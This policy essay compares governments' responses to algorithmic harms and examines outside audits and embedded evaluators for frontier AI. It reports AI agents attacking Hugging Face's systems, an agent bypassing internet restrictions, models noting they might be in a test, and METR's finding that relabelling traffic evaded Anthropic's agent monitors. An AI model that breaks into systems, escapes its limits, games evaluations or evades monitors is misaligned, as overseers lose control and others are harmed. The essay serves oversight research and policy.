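However, the reviews have mostly improved the text and done less to make departments follow it. Few assessments appeared in the first two years, and in the fourth review the Secretariat was still asking how to verify compliance. Canada had no equivalent of the Dutch parents or the Robodebt victims, whose stories put pressure on ministers. Officials running a review that attracts little attention can fix a definition, but they can't easily get a bigger budget or challenge a powerful department.

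### Why disasters move governments

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes an issue up the agenda. The idea comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which argues that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop more or less separately, and that a law becomes possible when they briefly come together. A disaster can bring them together, but only if somebody has already prepared a solution.

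Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

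Robodebt hardly fits this definition. The harm arrived in hundreds of thousands of separate letters over four years, and officials knew about the problem long before the public did. Each recipient could think the mistake was theirs alone. It took journalists, court cases and finally a Royal Commission to turn the separate cases into a single public event. In the Netherlands, parents, reporters and a few members of parliament did the same. Harm from government software is usually spread thinly across many people and rarely happens on a particular day, which probably explains much of the delay.

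The theory has weak points. It is easy to call a disaster a focusing event once a reform has followed, and to forget similar disasters that changed nothing. The theory doesn't explain Canada, and it explains how an issue gets attention better than what happens afterward. Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) is more useful for that later stage. It describes a cycle in which alarm gives way to the discovery that a solution would be expensive, after which most people lose interest. Australia followed that pattern. Guidance on legal advice came quickly, but the government had still not decided on an audit body three years later. Chaney told parliament that the memory of Robodebt was slowly fading.

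### Frontier rules before and after July 2026

Several rules for frontier AI were written without a disaster to prompt them. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the trigger was a popular product, not an accident. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those rules, came out on 10 July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025. All of these, and Illinois's SB 315, came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

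The code of practice came out 371 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and California's governor signed SB 53 290 days before the disclosure. These early rules were relatively mild, and none of them requires a developer to get a government's permission to release a model. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. The evidence suggests that lawmakers can agree on reporting duties without a disaster, but find it much harder to agree on a power to stop a release.

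Reactions came quickly after the attack. The delays for frontier AI in the table start from 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face told the public about it.

| Starting point | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch government resigns, January 2021 | National algorithm register opens, around the start of 2023 | about 2 years |
| Royal Commission reports on Robodebt, 7 July 2023 | Australian government accepts the recommendations, 13 November 2023 | 129 days |
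| Royal Commission reports on Robodebt, 7 July 2023 | Government announces work on a framework for automated decisions, 20 July 2026 | 3 years |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, 18 August | 33 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development, 12 September | 58 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | Companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | 75 days |
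| Hugging Face discloses the attack | Two members of Congress introduce the American AI Security Act, 10 November | 117 days |

A House bill to let the government shut down dangerous models came even sooner, before the end of July. The attack fits Birkland's definition much better than Robodebt does. It lasted three days and had a named victim, and nobody outside OpenAI had time to get used to the problem before it became news.

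OpenAI's first pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, 23 days later, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, but on either account the first pause had not been enough.

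Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

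These companies also have commercial reasons for their proposals. A leading company may not mind a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That doesn't make the proposals bad, but an outsider should ask who would write the rule and who would check it.

The White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On the day of the signing, he also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

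Seventy-five days is fast for an agreement between a government and six rival companies, but comparing it with Australia's three years is misleading because Australia is trying to write a law. A voluntary accord is closer to Australia's acceptance of the recommendations, which took 129 days and left the hard choices for later. The proper test of the accord will be whether, in a year, the auditors and board committees exist and any of them has told a company to stop.

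The July attack was also only one cause of what followed. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of that month, OpenAI's next model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, and some lawmakers had wanted tougher rules for years. Public attention can also help people who want fewer rules. The same concern could help pass both the draft federal bill that would block some state laws and the bills that would make government testing compulsory.

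### When governments can afford to learn from harm

Waiting to act until something has gone wrong is defensible, because nobody knows in advance which dangers are real, and rules based on guesses can burden harmless products while missing harmful ones. A disaster also makes it easier to find out what happened. Holmes could write 56 detailed recommendations because she could make officials hand over and explain their emails, which nobody would have let her do before the scheme caused harm.

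Reform after a scandal works when the harm is small, visible and repairable, and doesn't grow faster than the government can respond. Wrong debts meet some of these conditions, because a government can repay the money. But some harm is permanent even in welfare cases. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Social Mag reported that a family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months for aged-care help, a delay that a later payment can't make up for.

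Frontier models may meet none of these conditions, and developers release new ones quickly. If frontier rules took three years, as long as Australia has taken to announce work on a framework, and seven developers each released four models or major changes a year, there would be 84 releases in the meantime. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would increase about 500-fold over the same period. The trend may well slow, but models would still have changed substantially by the time a rule written for the ones that caused a disaster took effect.

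For these dangers, it makes more sense to compare the harm from restricting a safe model with the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Restricting a harmless model delays something useful, but the government can lift the restriction later. It can't undo an epidemic that a released model helped start. Unnecessary restrictions still do harm, and governments are often slow to repeal rules that no longer make sense, which is a good reason to copy Canada's scheduled reviews and to give strict rules an end date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping them.

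### Near misses

A near miss, an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't, can teach the lessons of a disaster without the deaths. It fits Birkland's definition, which includes events that only suggest worse to come. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted but released little radiation. Within nine months the American nuclear industry had set up a body to inspect its own plants, and the government regulator tightened its rules as well.

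A near miss can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned that others had taken a risk and escaped harm were more willing to take it themselves. A developer could react the same way to an attack that did limited damage, especially if a competitor was about to release a model. Robodebt's planners also went ahead after their early trial on old records had pushed debts up.

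Learning from a near miss also requires a way to warn others, as an aviation case shows. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots about the unclear instructions, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up a confidential reporting system only after the crash. It is run by NASA, and pilots who report their mistakes usually avoid a penalty.

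It was lucky that the victim in July 2026 was another company, which told the public. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about it. A developer has few commercial reasons to announce that its agents nearly escaped, but its rivals most need to know because they may be running similar tests that week.

A law could specify in advance which events require a response and what that response must be. For example, if an agent left its test environment, the developer might have to tell a government body within a few days, and that body might have to warn other developers and publish its findings within three months. The response would then not depend on press interest. Companies would be more willing to report incidents if, like pilots, they faced lighter penalties for what they admitted than for what others discovered, although a complete amnesty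 would be too lenient on careless companies.

Some dangers produce no visible near misses. If a chatbot helps someone with most of the steps towards making a virus and the person then gives up, only the developer can find out, and only by looking through the conversation. To count such cases, developers would have to search users' chats for dangerous requests, record those that got past the safeguards, and share the totals with each other and with the government.

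## What would make assessment by outsiders work?

Many rules and proposals for frontier AI rely on outsiders to check what developers report about themselves. Outside checks can fail too, as they have under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to have independent auditors test certain hiring software for bias. Researchers have studied how employers responded, and state auditors have examined how the city enforced the law.

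### New York City's audits of hiring software

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. Once a year, an auditor with no financial stake in the employer must calculate how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

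Suppose the software recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 38 of every 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the software. But publishing it would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal law.

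The employer chooses and pays the auditor. Most employers rent the software from a supplier, and the law puts no duties on suppliers. An audit of an algorithm needs access to the training data and the workings of the software, but according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, employers and their auditors typically don't have direct access to either.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, software counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. Two shops could rent the same program and only the first would need an audit, because it gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and experience 30% each, while the second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. An applicant can't tell which weights a shop has chosen, or whether managers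 at the second shop follow theirs.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen job seeker might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

We can't conclude that the other 95% broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study's sample leaned towards firms that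 hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. More reports appeared later, and by early November 2024 Gerchick et al. (2025) could collect 44, covering 116 audits.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown two ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the software.

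An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. The law therefore made publication riskiest for the employers whose results the public most needed to see.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She also said it had not received many complaints.

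The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found a likely reason. Auditors phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. According to the Comptroller, the department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

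The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a more active commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). It will probably catch more bad audits, but employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't apply will be harder to catch because they publish nothing to review.

### What the new frontier rules ask of outsiders

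New York's auditors lacked access to the software, and they worked for the employers they were judging. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, and no result counted as a failure. Bad results tended to go unpublished, and the office that could act mostly missed the problems that did become public. In Robodebt, too, the lawyers' warning never reached the ministers, who could have acted on it. Outside assessors therefore seem to need access to the system, appointment and pay that don't depend on the organisation under review, a standard set by someone else, published results, and a way to reach somebody who can act.

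The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives outsiders the clearest role in testing. Developers that sign it agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer can skip this step if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

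Under California's SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by explaining that it seldom uses them. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company testing agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would have to assess that risk regularly, but the state would get the company's own account.

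*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check the claims. This produces evidence for better laws later without turning today's guesses into rules. So far, the state has trusted companies more than it has checked their claims. The report warns that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

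New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, follows the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. From 2028, large developers must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with their duties under the law.

Two California bills deal with the assessors themselves. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors who misbehave. The table compares these measures with Local Law 144.

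| Measure | Access | Who appoints and pays? | Fixed standard | Publication | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Little, because the supplier holds the data | The employer | A set calculation with no pass mark | Summary on the employer's website | A city department, on complaints |
| EU code | Enough to test the model | The developer | Evaluations the code describes, with risk limits the developer sets | Summaries, with fuller reports to the AI Office | The European Commission, which can restrict a model |
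| SB 53 (California) | No right for outsiders | The developer, if it uses outsiders | The developer's own framework | Framework and summary of risks, minus sensitive details | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No right for outside evaluators | A state office does the overseeing | The developer's own framework | Framework | The state office and attorney general |
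| SB 315 (Illinois) | An auditor needs internal records to check compliance | The developer retains the auditor | The law's duties, including a framework the developer writes | Framework; readers would also need the auditor's findings | State officials, who don't approve releases |
| SB 813 (proposal) | Depends on the certifying body | The developer chooses from bodies the state approves | The certifier's, with state approval | Whether a model has a certificate | The certifier can withdraw its certificate |
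| AB 1405 (proposal) | No new right | The company, from enrolled auditors | Rules for auditors, not for models | A public list of auditors | A state agency hears complaints about auditors |

None of these measures satisfies all five conditions. The EU code comes closest because the Commission can restrict a model, but the developer still hires the evaluators.

The frontier laws avoid New York City's problem over who is covered. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. A developer can't escape these duties by changing how much weight it gives to a score. A smaller company could build a dangerous model with less computing and fall below the threshold, but an outsider can at least estimate who is above it.

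The lack of a fixed standard is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test for biological risks "as appropriate" before each release, and the company runs one short test. An Illinois auditor might truthfully report that the company complied. A rival might promise 12 tests, run 11 and fail its audit, although it did far more. Anyone comparing the two audits would draw the wrong conclusion about which company tested more. The state could fix this by setting a short list of tests that every developer must run, and letting the auditor check the rest against the framework.

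### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are chosen and paid. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a set fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the ordinary system often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories in that group cut their pollution.

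The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Chimney smoke is also much easier to measure twice than the danger of a frontier model. But the experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement distorts auditors' results, and that governments can design a better one without replacing the auditors.

A government could do something similar for frontier AI by charging developers a fee, putting the money in a fund, and letting a public body assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and contracts to include standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

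They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. New York's Comptroller played much the same role when its staff repeated the city's 32 reviews and found 17 problems where the city had found one.

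Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence an audit justifies, on a scale of four levels. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones, and say nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4.

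Stating the level of assurance would help readers more than a simple pass. A hospital choosing a model would know that auditors at level 1 had not tested whether the company was hiding something. The scale doesn't measure whether the model is safe, though, and a company could advertise a high level of assurance about an unimpressive result.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most third-party evaluators test a model over the internet, much as a customer would use it. They can learn what the model does, but not what it is allowed to access inside the company or who monitors it. Evaluators in an embedded assessment usually work in the company's offices and can examine both.

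METR did this first, in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one weakness METR found. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the label depended on a setting on the computer where the agent ran. Changing that setting relabelled the traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it.

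METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Outside testers could not have found it by asking the model questions, because it was in the surrounding software. METR also found that the monitors missed the work of subagents, which an agent launches to handle part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than 24 hours.

The pilot is good evidence that a single skilled person can find real faults in three weeks. It is weaker evidence of how good Anthropic's safeguards are overall, because METR tested only part of the monitoring. Anthropic had also agreed to the visit, and a company that expects to do badly is less likely to agree.

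The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August instead of the two they had planned. They had more questions after reading early versions of their report, and OpenAI agreed to further visits. They asked how the company had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of the agents' transcripts.

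The investigators could not query the model that carried out the attack, and they had no direct access to the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had only 144 hours, about a quarter of the roughly 580 needed to glance at every message and file. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, so METR's figures and its account of the attacking agents' motives rest partly on work that nobody fully checked.

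OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report did explain how significant the redactions were. Such a broad right could be used only to protect a company's security, but it would also let a less honest company hide its worst mistakes.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September. He promised a team of outside reviewers "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk staff. He also proposed letting a company remove sensitive details from the reviewers' reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

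These were still promises when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper that month, and the only embedded assessments they described were the pilot and the OpenAI investigation. It should be easy to tell whether a company has kept its word, because a real arrangement would have a named evaluator, written terms and a first report. If a team had started on 12 September, the day of Amodei's promise, and published every quarter, its first report would be due by 12 December. A report containing findings the company would have preferred to keep private would be stronger evidence than an announcement that evaluators have arrived.

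### Seven things to settle before the evaluators arrive

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should answer in advance: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to spend, when to do the assessment, what terms to work under, what to publish, and whom to tell about a serious problem.

They recommend starting with how internal agents are monitored, what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Checking behavior includes examining models during training, because bad behavior may be visible halfway through and hidden by the end. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, for example, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Anthropic's automated checks also failed to detect severe problems in a version of a model called Hacker-Opus, although it was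 strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders using different tests might catch such problems.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test systems, talk to staff and read documents, because each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, a document might claim that monitors catch 95% of dangerous actions. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the company measured this with very simple attacks, the evaluators could try harder ones. But staff may become guarded or move their conversations elsewhere when an evaluator is around. The paper sensibly proposes that evaluators see whatever company staff doing similar work would see, and that the company give them a reason for any request it refuses.

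The length of a visit affects what evaluators can notice. A fixed-length visit is easy to plan but may end just as something interesting turns up. A flexible visit lasts until the evaluators have answered their questions, but it is harder to budget for. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, because a developer's internal systems change so quickly that a visit in March would reveal little about them in August. Regulators in other industries already work this way. American nuclear regulators keep at least two inspectors at every power plant, and bank regulators have a permanent presence at the largest banks.

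If evaluators can't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. If the developer decides, it may invite them when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids this but gives the developer time to tidy up. Visits can also follow events such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, but evaluators then depend on the developer to report these. Surprise visits show normal conditions best, and food inspectors rely on them, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs a security check and a company laptop. Until permanent teams are possible, the paper favours regular visits, with extra ones after important events.

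The terms should protect both sides. Evaluators need written rights to information and a promise that the company won't sue them for testing within the agreed limits. The company needs rules on what they can copy or take home. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, control the text of their reports, and have no significant commercial ties to the company. The terms would also have to say who pays for the evaluators' time, which was the weakest point of New York City's law.

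What is published about an assessment can range from nothing to a detailed report. Saying only that an assessment took place could do more harm than publishing nothing, because readers may assume the model passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could ask for corrections and remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and when it would act on them.

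They are more cautious about an exit clause, which would let a company stop publication. It could persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would recreate New York City's problem, where companies could publish good audits and withhold bad ones. If a company insists on such a clause, the public should at least learn that the company used it.

The recommended route for serious problems is to go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. METR's report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no such formal route. Anthropic acted quickly anyway, but if it hadn't, the evaluators would have had no agreed way to escalate.

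The paper leaves reports to government for a later stage, because companies might refuse to take part if evaluators could report directly to the authorities. This seems too slow for the worst dangers. A board has a duty to the company and may face the same commercial pressure as the managers. Evaluators who discover that agents are breaking into other companies' systems should be able to tell a government body that day, and a short list of such emergencies would be easy to write into the agreement.

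### Objections from companies and critics

Companies worry that on-site evaluators will overhear a research plan or see an unreleased model and take that knowledge with them when they leave. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can limit the risk with company laptops, supervised access, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. With a long enough wait, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. On-site access can also be safer than remote access, because the company doesn't have to send passwords over the internet, where they could be stolen.

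The harder problem is that letting in outside evaluators could create evidence for a future lawsuit against the developer. After a data breach, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that its own security consultant had written. A developer that admits evaluators takes on a similar risk, while a rival that keeps them out avoids it. New York employers faced the same problem, and a better contract can reduce it but not remove it. A law that required embedded assessments of every large developer would remove the advantage of refusing. It could also stop plaintiffs from using an evaluator's finding as proof of fault if the company reported the problem and fixed it promptly. That protection shouldn't cover a company that ignored the finding.

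Cost is a weaker objection. Developers would have to spend staff time on security checks, interviews and preparing documents. But if each of seven developers hosted four evaluators, at $300,000 a year each, the evaluators would cost $8.4 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing one such incident could pay for the evaluators for years, though there is no guarantee that they would have prevented that one.

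Working on site gives evaluators useful access, but critics of the companies worry that it will also make them less independent. Someone who eats lunch with the safety team every day may come to trust its members and give them the benefit of the doubt, and she may hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest moving evaluators between companies, having colleagues who have never worked on site review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before they can join a developer. Senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised.

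These remedies lose knowledge that evaluators have built up. METR's evaluator at Anthropic needed to understand the company's systems to find the flaw in the labelling, and a replacement would have to learn them from scratch. Outside review is probably the better first protection, because it doesn't require anyone to leave. It would work best if the reviewers belonged to a different organisation from the evaluator, since the evaluator's colleagues work for the same employer, which wants the company to invite it back.

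Rotation also makes the shortage of qualified people worse. If the 28 evaluators in the example above each served for two years, the companies would need 14 new ones every year. Some would need the skills of a senior researcher at a developer, a job that usually pays far more. The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors show how small the field is. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, and the California office gained someone who understands the law. Banning everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave very few evaluators.

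Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form teams when none has all the necessary skills, and that a certification scheme help new ones enter the field. Expanding the field too quickly also has risks. New York City's law created demand for audits, but none of the reports in the Cornell study explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. If a government made embedded assessments compulsory everywhere next year, inexperienced evaluators might write similarly unhelpful reports and approve systems they didn't understand.

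A more realistic start would be permanent teams at the two or three developers with the most capable models, and event-based visits to the others. That would need perhaps a dozen people at first. The evaluators could publish their methods as they went, so that later teams would not have to start from nothing. Companies outside the first group might object that less scrutiny gave them less credibility, in which case they could volunteer for more.
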